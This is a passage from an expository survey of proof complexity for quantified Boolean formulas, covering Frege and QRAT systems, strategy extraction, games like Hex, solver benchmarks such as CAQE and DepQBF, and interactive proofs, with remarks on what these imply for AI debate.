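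*Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems*, from September 2026, still describes superpolynomial lower bounds for propositional Frege systems as a major open problem. Lower bounds are hard to prove even for much weaker systems. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, from October 2026, proves a lower bound for lines of depth 2, while the goal is a bound for every fixed depth. Beyersdorff and colleagues could prove exponential bounds for the QBF versions of these systems because a QBF, unlike a propositional formula, has a universal player, who can be forced to compute a function that is hard for circuits.

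Hard examples are also scarce. *Algebraic Proof Complexity* points out that the standard candidates, such as the pigeonhole formulas, have short Frege proofs. *Feasible Interpolation for QBF Resolution Calculi* reports that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, the interpolation method used to prove the clique bounds for resolution fails for Frege systems.

Researchers disagree about how far off a solution is. *Algebraic Proof Complexity* reports that some consider Frege lower bounds even harder to prove than explicit circuit lower bounds. *Generating Matrix Identities and Proof Complexity* (2013) is less pessimistic. The best lower bound for extended Frege was then only linear in formula length, but the formal barriers that rule out many approaches to circuit lower bounds had no known counterpart for proofs.

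### Solver systems, QRAT and G

Chew and Slivovsky prove that extended Frege with universal reduction simulates the main proof systems behind QBF solvers. These include merge resolution, IR-calc and its extension IRM-calc, and long-distance Q-resolution, which lets some clauses contain both a universal variable and its negation. Extended Frege with universal reduction also simulates Q-resolution and ∀Exp+Res, because IR-calc simulates both. It simulates QU-resolution directly, since it can carry out every resolution step and has the same reduction rule. Any short refutation in these systems can therefore be translated into a short refutation in extended Frege with universal reduction.

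Their proof for merge resolution shows how extension variables help. Extended Frege uses them to name each node of the partial strategies attached to a clause, then proves "if the universal variables follow the strategies, the clause is true". The last clause is empty and therefore false, so the universal variables cannot all follow the complete strategy. It follows that "some u differs from its circuit", and universal reduction finishes the refutation as before.

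Two stronger systems, QRAT and G, simulate extended Frege with universal reduction. QRAT's designers built it to record how solvers simplify formulas, and it still works with clauses. Its rules can add or delete a clause if a quick test shows that the change cannot affect whether the QBF is true, so an added clause need not follow from the others. *QRAT Polynomially Simulates Merge Resolution* (Chede and Shukla, 2021) shows that QRAT has short refutations of a "squared" version of the equality formulas, which is exponentially hard for QU-resolution, ∀Exp+Res and IR-calc. QRAT also has short refutations of the other formula families that researchers had used to separate the systems it simulates.

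The lines of G may contain quantifiers. A proof in G can use a lemma such as "the universal player can win from this position", which describes all possible continuations of the game. Extended Frege must instead supply circuits for the universal player's moves. The subsystem G₁ allows only lemmas with a single type of quantifier, but it still simulates extended Frege with universal reduction, even when its proofs may use each line only once. Under standard complexity assumptions, the reverse simulation fails. Proving this without assumptions would require a superpolynomial lower bound for the weaker system, and therefore one of the two breakthroughs described above. G and QRAT are more powerful, but they lack strategy extraction unless P = PSPACE.

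| System | Lines | Equality formulas | Parity formulas | Superpolynomial lower bound for some false QBFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QU-resolution | Clauses | Exponential | Exponential | Proved |
| Bounded-depth Frege with gates for p = 3, and universal reduction | Formulas of bounded depth | Short | Exponential | Proved |
| Frege with universal reduction | Any propositional formulas | Short | Short | Open |
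| Extended Frege with universal reduction | Formulas with defined names, or circuits | Short | Short | Open |
| QRAT | Clauses, with stronger rules | Short | Short | Open |
| G | Quantified formulas | Short | Short | Open |

### A limit on every proof system

Some proof system has polynomial-size proofs of all true QBFs if and only if NP = PSPACE. An algorithm could check such proofs in polynomial time, so deciding QBFs, and therefore every problem in PSPACE, would be in NP. Conversely, if NP = PSPACE, every true QBF has short evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, and a proof system can use that evidence as its proofs. The same criterion applies to refutations, because swapping the quantifiers of a false QBF and negating the formula inside them gives a true QBF.

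If NP and PSPACE differ, as is usually conjectured, then every proof system, however rich its statements, lacks polynomial-size refutations for some false QBFs. A proof that they differ would also separate P from PSPACE, which nobody has done.

Debates avoid this limit because they are interactive. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE with a transcript of polynomial length. So if NP ≠ PSPACE, short debates can settle some kinds of questions for which no proof system has short proofs of all the correct answers.

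### Judges and experts' concepts

Suppose two debaters argue about a written refutation of the equality formula with n = 50. If the judge accepts only clauses, the honest debater has to commit to at least 2⁵⁰ lines, and finding a disputed line by repeatedly halving the refutation takes about 50 questions. If the judge also accepts "some xᵢ differs from uᵢ", 351 lines and about nine questions are enough. This cuts the number of questions by a factor of about six and the length of the refutation by a factor of more than 10¹². This suggests that a judge who requires an expert to restate everything in elementary terms may be asking for an infeasibly long argument, even if the expert is right and has a short one.

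The judge doesn't necessarily have to understand the expert's concept. A judge can check the parity refutation without knowing that pₙ means "an odd number of the bits are 1", by confirming that each pᵢ is a new name with a proper definition and that each later line follows from earlier ones. The definitions can't introduce a falsehood, because a new name places no restriction on the old variables. Expert terms in ordinary language lack this guarantee, since they may be vague or carry assumptions that the judge hasn't accepted. Experiments are needed to find out how well lay judges cope with such terms.

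A suitable vocabulary also doesn't help a debater who can't find the short proof. For the equality formulas, the refutation is easy to find because the copying strategy is obvious. In general, though, extended Frege allows any formula as a definition, and its rules don't indicate which definitions will be useful. An algorithm that found a refutation of every false QBF in time polynomial in the formula's length would also decide which QBFs are false, so P would equal PSPACE. If NP = PSPACE, every false QBF would have a short refutation, but no efficient algorithm could find them all unless P = NP.

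## How hard can it be to compute the honest debater's next move?

A debater who cannot find a refutation may still be able to compute winning moves. Chen gives a family of false formulas whose refutations are exponentially long but whose winning moves are simple. The nth formula has the prefix ∃x₁∀y₁ … ∃xₙ∀yₙ, and its matrix is false exactly when the sum of all 2n variables leaves the same remainder as n when divided by 3. Bob, the universal player, wins by setting each yᵢ to the opposite of xᵢ, which takes only n "not" gates. Each pair then adds up to 1, so the total is n, the matrix is false, and Alice loses.

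Chen treats such a strategy, written as circuits, as a certificate. Evaluating a circuit takes one step per gate, so a debater with a small certificate can compute every move quickly. Conversely, one can turn any fast algorithm for choosing moves into small circuits. No certificate needs to be larger than a set of lookup tables, with 2ᵏ entries for a move that depends on k earlier bits. Whether every formula has a much smaller certificate depends on how well small circuits can solve PSPACE problems.

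### From deciding formulas to playing them

Suppose Bob is in a winning position and can tell whether any QBF is true. Before each move, he substitutes 0 for his next variable and tests the formula that remains. If it is false, he plays 0. If it is true, he plays 1, which must win because at least one of the two values does. For example, suppose the formula is ∃x ∀u ∃t (x ∨ u ∨ ¬t) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬t) ∧ (t) and Alice opens with x = 1. Substituting u = 0 leaves only the clause (t), which Alice can satisfy, so Bob plays u = 1.

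This takes one test for each of Bob's variables. Alice can play true formulas in the same way. Choosing a move is therefore never harder than deciding a QBF, and always needs only polynomial memory. If every problem in PSPACE had polynomial-size circuits, every QBF would have a polynomial-size certificate, because those circuits could carry out the tests.

### From playing to deciding

The converse also holds. Take any problem L in PSPACE, and write L(x) = 1 if the answer to question x is yes and L(x) = 0 if it is no. The statement

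∀x ∃b (b = L(x))

means that every question of a given length has an answer, which is trivially true. But a certificate for it includes a circuit that takes x and outputs b, and that circuit solves L for every question of that length.

L(x) is not yet an ordinary formula, so the statement has to be put into standard form. Because L is in PSPACE, there is a QBF Qz φ(x, z) of polynomial length that is true exactly when L(x) = 1. Here Qz stands for a whole series of quantified variables. Exchanging every ∀ and ∃ in the series (written Q̄) and negating φ gives a formula for L(x) = 0. The two formulas can use separate variables z and z′, so all the quantifiers can move to the front:

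∀x ∃b Qz Q̄z′ (¬b ∨ φ(x, z)) ∧ (b ∨ ¬φ(x, z′))

Adding a few existential variables at the end turns the matrix into clauses. If Alice answers b = 1 when L(x) = 0, she has to defend Qz φ(x, z), which is false, so a good opponent beats her. If she answers b = 0 when L(x) = 1, she has to defend the other half, which is also false. Every winning strategy must therefore compute L(x) at this move, no matter how it plays afterwards.

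So if all true formulas had polynomial-size certificates, PSPACE would be contained in P/poly. The previous argument proves the converse, so the two statements are equivalent.

We can also read the formula as a debate, though this is an inference rather than a published result. Bob picks a question, Alice answers it with one bit, and the remaining moves are an argument about her answer. Debate makes the judge's work easier, but an honest debater still has to know the answer, and in the worst case, computing Alice's first move is as hard as solving the problem the debate is supposed to settle.

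### What small certificates would imply

Most complexity theorists doubt that PSPACE is inside P/poly, partly because of an argument that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980. Its best-known version shows that if polynomial-size circuits can decide satisfiability, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, so two alternating quantifiers can express anything that a larger fixed number can.

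The version for PSPACE is easy to describe. Suppose a small circuit C decides every QBF up to some length. One can test C without already knowing which formulas are true, because its answers have to fit together:

- For a formula without quantifiers, C must output the formula's value.
- For ∃v ψ, it must output 1 exactly when it outputs 1 for ψ with v = 0 or for ψ with v = 1.
- For ∀v ψ, it must output 1 exactly when it outputs 1 for both.

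A circuit that passes every such test is correct on formulas with no quantifiers, therefore on formulas with one quantifier, and so on. A QBF Φ is then true exactly when some circuit C outputs 1 on Φ and passes the test at every formula ψ. This condition has only two blocks of quantifiers, so all of PSPACE would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

A debate with two statements could then settle every question that a debate with polynomially many statements can. Alice would write down C, Bob would name one formula on which C's answers contradict each other, and the judge would run C a few times to check. So if longer debates can settle more questions than two-statement debates, some QBFs have no small certificates.

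The equivalence and the collapse are theorems. It is still a conjecture that PSPACE is not inside P/poly, so nobody has ruled out that every formula has a small certificate. Even if every formula has one, finding it could be infeasible.

### Formulas with two blocks

Boolean functional synthesis is the search for small certificates when the formula has two blocks, ∀Y ∃X F(X, Y). The bits of Y are inputs, the bits of X are outputs, and F specifies which outputs are acceptable. The task is to build circuits, called Skolem functions, that produce an acceptable X whenever one exists.

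Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?*, use the clique problem to show that Skolem functions can be hard to compute. Y describes a graph with n vertices and a number k, with one bit for each possible edge. X has one bit per vertex and marks a set of vertices. F checks that every two marked vertices share an edge and that exactly k vertices are marked, which takes on the order of n² gates. Feeding the output of F's Skolem functions back into F gives 1 exactly when the graph has a k-clique, so the combined circuit solves an NP-complete problem.

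This yields three conditional lower bounds:

- Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every synthesis problem.
- Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, some specifications have only Skolem functions of superpolynomial size.
- Unless the non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis fails, some specifications have only Skolem functions of exponential size.

The third bound assumes a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability gives subexponential Skolem functions. For a given Y, the algorithm can find X one bit at a time, just as Bob found his moves. The first two bounds do not rely on that hypothesis, and on their own they do not rule out Skolem functions that are larger than any polynomial but smaller than 2^(cm) for every constant c > 0, where m is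 the size of F.

These bounds don't apply directly to an honest debater. The formula ∀Y ∃X F(X, Y) is false because some graphs have no k-clique, so Bob is the honest player, and his certificate is a single such graph. Alice needs the hard circuits only to win against opponents who pick graphs that have a k-clique.

An extra bit repairs this. If Alice first has to state whether the graph has a k-clique, the formula becomes

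∀Y ∃b ∃X ∀X′ (¬b ∨ F(X, Y)) ∧ (b ∨ ¬F(X′, Y)).

This formula is always true, because Alice can answer correctly and then either show a clique or wait for Bob to fail to find one. Her circuit for b decides the clique problem, so even with a small, fixed number of turns, some honest debaters need superpolynomial circuits unless NP is contained in P/poly.

In the special case of true formulas with only two blocks, every input has an acceptable output, but finding it can still be hard. *A Normal Form Characterization for Efficient Boolean Skolem Function Synthesis* (2021) uses factoring as an example of a synthesis problem.

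Other specifications have a simple structure that makes the moves easy to compute. If changing an output bit from 0 to 1 never makes F false, Alice can always set that bit to 1. Akshay and colleagues test for this with one call to a satisfiability solver per bit. Their algorithm always finds exact Skolem functions of polynomial size if no "and" gate in the circuit for F joins one part that contains a literal with another that contains its negation.

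For integers, an exponential lower bound has been proved without relying on a conjecture. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (Akshay, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies specifications in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition and comparison but no multiplication of variables. Its circuits use gates for linear functions, maximum, division by a constant with rounding, and a test for zero. The paper constructs specifications of size polynomial in n for which every such circuit has size at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0. The bound applies only to circuits made of these gates, so it doesn't rule out a faster program of another kind. The paper also shows that synthesis for specifications with one input and one output is as hard as Boolean functional synthesis in general.

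### Checking a certificate

Suppose Bob gives a certificate for the equality formula with n = 50, and its circuits copy Alice's fifty bits correctly on all but one of the 2⁵⁰ possible openings. A million games against random openings would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing the mistake.

A better method is to substitute Bob's circuits into the matrix, which leaves an ordinary formula in Alice's variables. Chew and Clymo explain in *How QBF Expansion Makes Strategy Extraction Hard* that this formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the certificate is correct. A satisfying assignment is a game that Bob loses, so a faulty certificate always has a short disproof, which puts certificate checking in coNP. Nobody knows of an equally short confirmation for every correct certificate. Checking is also as hard as any problem in coNP, because a QBF may have no universal variables. Bob's certificate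 is then empty, and checking it means showing that an ordinary formula is unsatisfiable.

Judging a single game is much easier, because the judge only has to evaluate the matrix, which takes time proportional to its length. In a debate, the judge never checks Bob's certificate, and Alice has to find an opening that beats it. If she can't find one, a flawed strategy wins just as often as a perfect one.

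### Proofs that do not contain a strategy

In Q-resolution and extended Frege with universal reduction, Bob can turn a refutation into a certificate. For QRAT and G, this is possible in polynomial time only if P = PSPACE. Chew and Clymo introduce their proof for QRAT with a rumour about chess. An anonymous player supposedly challenged Alekhine and Bogoljubov to separate correspondence games and passed each master's moves to the other. The player was sure to win or draw at least one game without thinking of a single move.

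Chew and Clymo build the same trick into a formula. For any QBF Ψ, they combine the claim "Ψ is true" with the claim "Ψ is false", using separate variables for each half. The combination is false whatever Ψ is. They arrange the quantifiers so that, for each pair of matching variables, Alice moves first and Bob can copy her move into the other half. Both halves then end with the same assignment, which cannot make the matrix of Ψ both true and false. As with the equality formulas, a refutation derives "some variable differs from its copy" and removes one pair at a time. The refutation's size is at most quadratic in the length of the formula, and an algorithm can write the refutation in polynomial time without knowing whether Ψ is true.

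Chew and Clymo then put a universal variable u in front. Bob can set u to 0, which leaves only the claim that Ψ is true, or to 1, which leaves only the claim that Ψ is false. He now has to pick the false claim before the game begins, and copying no longer helps because it might win him only the half he didn't choose.

The new formula still has a short refutation in QRAT. The system's strongest rule, extended universal reduction, can delete u from a clause when no chain of possible resolution steps leads from that clause to one containing ¬u. The two halves share no variables except u, so no such chain exists. Deleting u everywhere leaves the earlier formula, which has the short refutation based on copying.

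If Bob could extract a strategy from every QRAT refutation in polynomial time, he could decide any QBF Ψ:

1. Build the formula with u in front and write down its refutation.
2. Extract a winning strategy.
3. Look at its first move. If u is 0, Ψ is false, and if u is 1, Ψ is true.

This would put PSPACE inside P. Conversely, if P = PSPACE, Bob can compute each move from the formula without the refutation. For any one Ψ, the correct value of u is a single fixed bit, so this opening move doesn't need a large circuit, but finding out which bit it is remains hard.

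Chew and Clymo illustrate the gap in *Equivalences of Refutational QRAT* with a simpler chess game in which a player chooses a colour and then plays. It is easy to prove that perfect play with the better colour guarantees at least a draw, but the player still has to find the moves.

Splitting the formula into the cases u = 0 and u = 1 would work as well as the special rule. ∀Exp+Res makes the same kind of split but still allows extraction, because its clauses are too weak to relate the two halves. A resolution refutation of two claims that share no variables has to refute one of them, and Bob can see which. A stronger system can express that the assignments in the two halves are equal, so it can refute the combination without refuting either half alone.

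Extraction can fail for much simpler formulas too. Suppose two claims A and B share some variables p, and no assignment satisfies both. Alice sets p, Bob chooses which claim to attack, and Alice must satisfy it. Chew and Clymo show that extracting Bob's choice from an expansion-based refutation requires feasible interpolation, the ability to turn any proof that A and B conflict into a small circuit that, for each setting of p, picks a claim that is false. Under plausible cryptographic assumptions, Frege systems lack this property. Bob can then have a short proof that the claims conflict and still be unable to work out which one to challenge.

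Efficient strategy extraction fails in QRAT only for false formulas. When the formula is true, Alice can extract a strategy from any QRAT proof in polynomial time. Chew and Heule note in *Relating existing powerful proof systems for QBF* that Bob could do the same for false formulas if QRAT lacked extended universal reduction.

They also prove that G simulates QRAT, so extraction from G is just as hard. G's own derivation shows why. It starts from the contradiction (Ψ ∨ Ψ) ∧ (¬Ψ ∨ ¬Ψ) and replaces the second formula in each bracket, giving ∀z (Ψ ∨ z) ∧ (¬Ψ ∨ ¬z). G permits this because its rules accept an entire QBF as the value of a variable. The proof thus correctly describes Bob's first move as "the truth value of Ψ", but Bob has to decide Ψ before he can use that description.

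### Hex

The board game Hex shows the same gap without any special construction. Two players take turns colouring cells on a board of hexagons. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws.

John Nash observed that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could colour any cell, then follow that strategy as if playing second. The extra cell can never do harm, and if the strategy later requires that cell, the first player colours another one instead. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible.

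This "strategy-stealing" argument works for boards of every size but doesn't show where to play. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, such arguments identify the winner of many games for which nobody knows a polynomial-time winning strategy.

The game of Chomp has an even shorter proof that the first player can win. Players take turns biting squares from a chocolate bar. Each bite removes a chosen square and everything below and to the left of it, and whoever eats the poisoned top-right square loses. Either opening with only the bottom-left square wins, or the opponent has a winning reply. But any reply leaves a position that the first player could have reached in one bite, so in the second case the first player can win by opening with that bite instead. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) reduces this proof to the tautology "X or not X".

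Bodwin and Grossman ask how hard it is to find the winning move in games like these. Stefan Reisch had proved that deciding who wins from a partly filled Hex board is PSPACE-complete. They take such a board, with Red to move, and build a new game from two copies of it and two tokens, r and b. The players take turns claiming tokens and cells, and both have the same three ways to win:

- hold both tokens;
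- hold r and complete a red connection on at least one copy;
- hold b and complete a blue connection on both copies.

The first player has a winning strategy by strategy stealing, because both players have the same goals and the game cannot end in a draw. If Blue wins on the original board, the only winning first move is to take b. If Red wins there, taking b loses, because the opponent takes r, lets the first player move on one copy, and then starts on the other copy as Red. Finding a winning first move therefore reveals who wins the original position, which makes it PSPACE-hard, even though the proof that such a move exists is only a few lines long.

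This result applies to a class of games that includes Hex, but not to Hex specifically. Reisch's theorem doesn't settle whether perfect play from an empty board is hard, because a skilled player might avoid the hard positions. Proving that finding the opening move in Hex is PSPACE-hard would be a breakthrough, because the only input is the size of the board, and PSPACE-hardness for such a sparse set of inputs would imply that P = NP or that NP ≠ PSPACE. Bodwin and Grossman also leave open whether there are polynomial-size circuits that play Hex perfectly, even if finding them is hard.

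## How large are proofs and strategies in practice?

Lower bounds on proof size concern the shortest refutation that exists, and researchers usually prove them for formulas built to be hard. A QBF solver, by contrast, has to search for a refutation or a winning strategy for whatever formula it is given. Similarly, a trained debater has to find its moves.

### Three ways to search

A small false formula from *Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE* shows how the main types of solver work. Its prefix is ∃x₁x₂ ∀u₁u₂ ∃y₁y₂, and it has six clauses:

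1. (x₁ ∨ u₁ ∨ y₁)
2. (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ u₂ ∨ y₂)
3. (¬y₁ ∨ ¬y₂)
4. (¬x₁ ∨ ¬u₁ ∨ y₁)
5. (¬x₁ ∨ ¬u₂ ∨ y₂)
6. (¬x₂ ∨ ¬u₂ ∨ y₂)

The universal player wins by setting u₁ to x₁ and u₂ to x₁ ∨ x₂. The other clauses then force y₁ and y₂ to be 1, which violates clause 3.

Quantified conflict-driven clause learning (QCDCL) extends the standard method for ordinary satisfiability. The solver chooses values in the order of the prefix, and after each choice it fills in every value that a clause forces. When a clause fails, the solver traces the failure back to earlier choices and records the result as a new clause. Suppose it starts with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and u₁ = 0. Clause 1 forces y₁ = 1, and clause 3 then forces y₂ = 0. This leaves only u₂ in clause 2, and universal reduction deletes it, so the clause fails. Resolving clause 2 with clauses 3 and 1 and deleting the universal literals gives (x₁ ∨ x₂), which rules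 out setting both x₁ and x₂ to 0. Two more conflicts give (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁), and no values of x₁ and x₂ satisfy all three new clauses. QCDCL solvers such as DepQBF can also learn from assignments that satisfy the matrix, which they record as cubes (literals joined by "and").

Expansion solvers such as RAReQS copy the later existential variables for each universal reply, as ∀Exp+Res does, but they add replies only as needed. The solver looks for an opening that survives all the replies collected so far, then for a new reply that beats this opening. In the example, the replies 00, 01 and 11 rule out all four openings, so the solver never has to add 10.

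CAQE (clausal abstraction for quantifier elimination) works through the formula one quantifier block at a time and compares openings by the clauses they satisfy. The opening 10 satisfies clauses 1, 2 and 6, while 11 satisfies only clauses 1 and 2. If the existential player loses after 10, the player also loses after 11, because 11 leaves more clauses to satisfy. After each failed opening, CAQE therefore uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver to find an opening that satisfies at least one clause the failed one did not. Once 00, 01 and 10 have failed, no such opening is left and the formula is false. At universal blocks, the best moves instead satisfy as few clauses as possible.

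### Solvers do not match their proof systems

For formulas without quantifiers, conflict-driven solvers and resolution simulate each other. The proof of this assumes that the solver makes ideal choices and restarts very often. A solver with the decision heuristics used in practice can be exponentially weaker than resolution.

Beyersdorff and Böhm (2023) proved in *Understanding the Relative Strength of QBF CDCL Solvers and QBF Resolution* that QCDCL and Q-resolution are incomparable, even when QCDCL makes ideal choices. Each has short proofs of some formulas that require exponentially longer proofs in the other.

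QCDCL is stronger than Q-resolution on the parity formulas, which it can refute quickly even though they need exponentially long Q-resolution refutations. When QCDCL learns a clause, it may use steps of long-distance Q-resolution, which can produce a clause with both u and ¬u if the variable resolved on comes before u in the prefix. The short runs on the parity formulas must use such steps, because otherwise they would yield short Q-resolution refutations.

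In the other direction, Beyersdorff and Böhm constructed "trapdoor" formulas, which contain a pigeonhole formula but also have a short Q-resolution refutation. QCDCL must choose values in the order of the prefix, which on these formulas forces it to refute the pigeonhole part, and that takes exponentially long. This is true however the solver selects the clauses it learns. Beyersdorff and Böhm also obtained a version of QCDCL that is exactly as strong as Q-resolution by changing both the order of choices and the rule for filling in forced values.

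The equality formulas and a large class of random QBFs are exponentially hard for QCDCL without cube learning. With cube learning, QCDCL can refute the nth equality formula with a proof of size proportional to n², although every QU-resolution refutation of that formula has at least 2ⁿ lines. A lower bound for a proof system therefore applies to a solver only if the system can simulate everything the solver does.

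### The puzzle of CAQE

Versions of CAQE have won the track for prenex CNF formulas, the standard form with a quantifier prefix followed by clauses, in every QBF evaluation since 2017. But *Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE* finds that CAQE's core procedure is weak when measured by proof size.

The analysis turns runs of the core procedure into refutations in a proof system. Each call to the SAT solver counts as one step, however long it takes. For the six-clause formula, a run that always guesses the right universal reply has three openings, three replies and three final SAT calls, so its size is 9. Strategy size, the number of different replies, is a lower bound on the size of any such refutation.

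A second measure, CAQE width, gives a stronger bound. A move of the existential player is optimal if no other move satisfies all the same clauses and at least one more. For each winning strategy of the universal player, consider the largest number of optimal moves available at any position the existential player can reach by optimal moves, counting moves that satisfy the same clauses as one. The width is the smallest such number over all winning strategies. If the width is w and the prefix switches from ∃ to ∀ m times, every core refutation has size at least w, and some refutation has size at most (2m + 2)·wᵐ. For the six-clause formula, w = 3 and m = 1, so the bounds are 3 and 12. For the nth equality formula, w = 2ⁿ.

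Width can be large even when a very small strategy wins. Take n separate copies of the formula with the eight-line refutation and join them with "and". Refuting one copy refutes the whole formula, so eight lines of Q-resolution are still enough. The universal player needs only two replies, because setting u₁ to x₁ and every other u to 0 always wins. But any two openings satisfy different clauses, so the core procedure has to try all 2ⁿ openings.

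The paper compares the core procedure with two stronger systems, under several conditions:

- Q-resolution with an NP oracle simulates it on false formulas with a bounded number of quantifier alternations. The reverse simulation fails, as the n separate copies show.
- QCDCL simulates it on false formulas with three blocks, ∃∀∃, if purely propositional steps are free and a preprocessing step first adds the same new universal variable to every clause. The reverse simulation fails if QCDCL may learn cubes, as the equality formulas show.

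Both simulations establish that a short refutation exists, but not that anyone can compute it efficiently from CAQE's run.

The model also omits two optimisations that the real solver uses. One is the reuse of constraints learned in other parts of the search. The other is "failed assumptions", where the SAT solver reports which of the remaining clauses it needed to show that an opening loses. This can make a great difference on the n separate copies. If each report names the clauses of only one copy, CAQE can rule out every opening that gives that copy's x the same value. After at most n + 1 failed openings, some x has no value left. (The calculation is not in the paper, which leaves failed assumptions to future work.)

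Another suggested explanation is that CAQE relies heavily on SAT solvers. Its developers can plug in the latest SAT solver without changing the rest of the program, while a QCDCL solver has its own built-in search and would need extensive rewriting. The comparison by proof size leaves out this advantage because it doesn't count propositional reasoning for either solver.

### What the evaluations measure

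Preprocessing also affects the results. In *DepQBF 6.0*, Lonsing and Egly (2017) ran several solvers on the 825 prenex CNF formulas from the 2016 evaluation, with a 30-minute limit per formula. They ran each solver on the original formulas and on versions simplified by the preprocessor Bloqqer. Bloqqer alone solved 354 formulas and removed every universal variable from another 69. The last two columns of the table cover the preprocessed versions of the other 402.

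| Solver | Original (825) | Preprocessed (825) | At most two alternations (270) | Three or more alternations (132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAReQS (expansion) | 341 | 633 | 157 | 62 |
| DepQBF (QCDCL) | 458 | 601 | 107 | 81 |
| CAQE | 378 | 596 | 118 | 64 |

RAReQS moved from last to first among these three solvers once Bloqqer had simplified the formulas, but DepQBF was still ahead on those with many alternations. AIGSolve solved the most formulas without preprocessing (603), but only 567 with it. These results predate CAQE's run of victories, but they show how much a ranking depends on the choice of formulas and on preprocessing. QBFLIB's *caqe-picosat* entry, for example, packages CAQE with a SAT solver and Bloqqer, so its results don't measure the core procedure alone.

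### What it costs to produce a proof

Solvers can have subtle bugs, so users want proofs that a separate program can check. SAT solvers share a standard proof format, but Chew and Slivovsky report that QBF solvers have no agreed format because each type basically works in its own proof system. The call for this year's evaluation, QBFGallery (2026), listed six tracks, with a certified track to be added possibly if there were enough submissions.

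Some techniques that make a solver faster also make its proofs harder to record. DepQBF 6.0 can use other decision procedures to recognise early that a partly assigned formula is true, then learn a cube from the result. A proof that includes such a step may lack the information needed to extract a strategy, and DepQBF can't write proofs for true formulas when this feature is on. Without it, DepQBF solved 393 of the 825 original formulas instead of 458. To write proofs, DepQBF also has to turn off its analysis of which variables really depend on one another. CAQE began in 2015 as a certifying solver, but by 2023 its latest version produced no certificates.

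Checking proofs can slow SAT solvers too. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered this year's SAT Competition with a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checks proofs as it runs. This version performed significantly worse than the ordinary one, but it also used a different underlying SAT solver, so proof checking may not explain the whole difference.

*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner et al., 2023) measured the proofs that the solver PGBDDQ produced for QBFs encoding a game of placing dominoes in a line. PGBDDQ uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a formula as a branching diagram that tests variables in a fixed order and shares identical parts. For false formulas with size parameter n, the proof took up 8.45 MiB at n = 10, 199 MiB at n = 20 and about 7,470 MiB at n = 40. Finding the largest proof took 80 minutes, and checking it took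 another 91. Doubling n multiplied the proof size by about 24 and then by about 38, but three sizes are too few to show whether the growth is polynomial or exponential.

These are sizes of complete proofs, and a winning strategy can be much smaller, as it is for the equality formulas.

### Checking a solver by asking it questions

Couillard and colleagues use an interactive protocol, in which a verifier questions a prover instead of receiving the whole proof. Such protocols exist for every problem in PSPACE if the verifier may toss coins and accept a tiny chance of error, a result from around 1990 known as IP = PSPACE. Earlier protocols were impractical because the honest prover had to work through an exponentially large truth table.

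The protocol first turns the formula into a polynomial. "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also ask for its value at other points, such as x = 17, where the formula has no meaning. A quantifier becomes a combination of the two cases x = 0 and x = 1. Since x² = x in both cases, the protocol can keep replacing x² with x so that the degree never exceeds 2.

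The prover begins with a claim about the whole formula. In each round the verifier checks that the prover's answers fit the current claim, then replaces it with claims about smaller parts, often at a randomly chosen point. A wrong polynomial of degree at most 2 can agree with the right one at no more than two points. The program picks from 2⁶¹ − 1 points, so a false claim almost certainly leads to another false claim about a smaller part. At the end only single variables and constants remain, and the verifier can compute their values directly. The verifier thus uses random points to catch false claims, whereas a debate relies on the opponent to do so.

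Couillard and colleagues noticed that a BDD already represents the polynomials the honest prover needs. If solving the formula with BDDs takes time T, their implementation prepares and answers all the questions in time proportional to T. The verifier's time depends on the formula's length and the number of variables, but not on the size of the BDDs.

A solver called blic implements this protocol. It was tested on 172 false formulas from the crafted-instances track of the 2022 evaluation, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 96, compared with 98 for CAQE, 91 for PGBDDQ and 87 for DepQBF. All except CAQE also had to produce certificates. The prover's overhead was about 2.8 times the work of computing the BDDs. The chance of accepting a false answer was at most 10⁻⁸·⁹, or about one in 800 million, and repeating the check reduces it further.

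On the false domino formulas, the savings were much larger:

| n | PGBDDQ: proof size | PGBDDQ: checking time | blic: data exchanged | blic: verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.45 MiB | 3.8 s | 1.20 MiB | 0.01 s |
| 20 | 199 MiB | 79 s | 11.6 MiB | 0.06 s |
| 40 | 7,468 MiB | 5,464 s | 133 MiB | 0.99 s |

Part of the gap comes from the software, since PGBDDQ and its checker are Python programs that use a text format, while blic is written in C++. The protocol also doesn't always save data. In one benchmark family, based on the formulas of Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel, there are many variables but the BDDs are very small. The messages are no smaller than the proofs, and the verifier's time is not negligible. The original formulas need exponentially long Q-resolution refutations, so the small BDDs are another case where difficulty depends on the method.

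The honest prover still has to solve the formula, and BDDs can grow exponentially. Couillard and colleagues left out the main prenex CNF track because its formulas have many variables, which BDD solvers handle poorly without further optimisation. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) notes that no modern SAT solver uses BDDs. It presents a protocol for the Davis–Putnam procedure, an older method that eliminates variables by resolution, as a step towards the algorithms that solvers use today.

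### From solvers to debaters

No published work appears to use solver benchmarks as evidence about debate, so any comparison is an inference. The benchmarks show that programs can solve many QBFs even though the general problem is PSPACE-complete. An honest debater might likewise do well on the questions people actually ask, even if some questions are too hard. CAQE's record also suggests that worst-case proof size poorly predicts which search method will do best.

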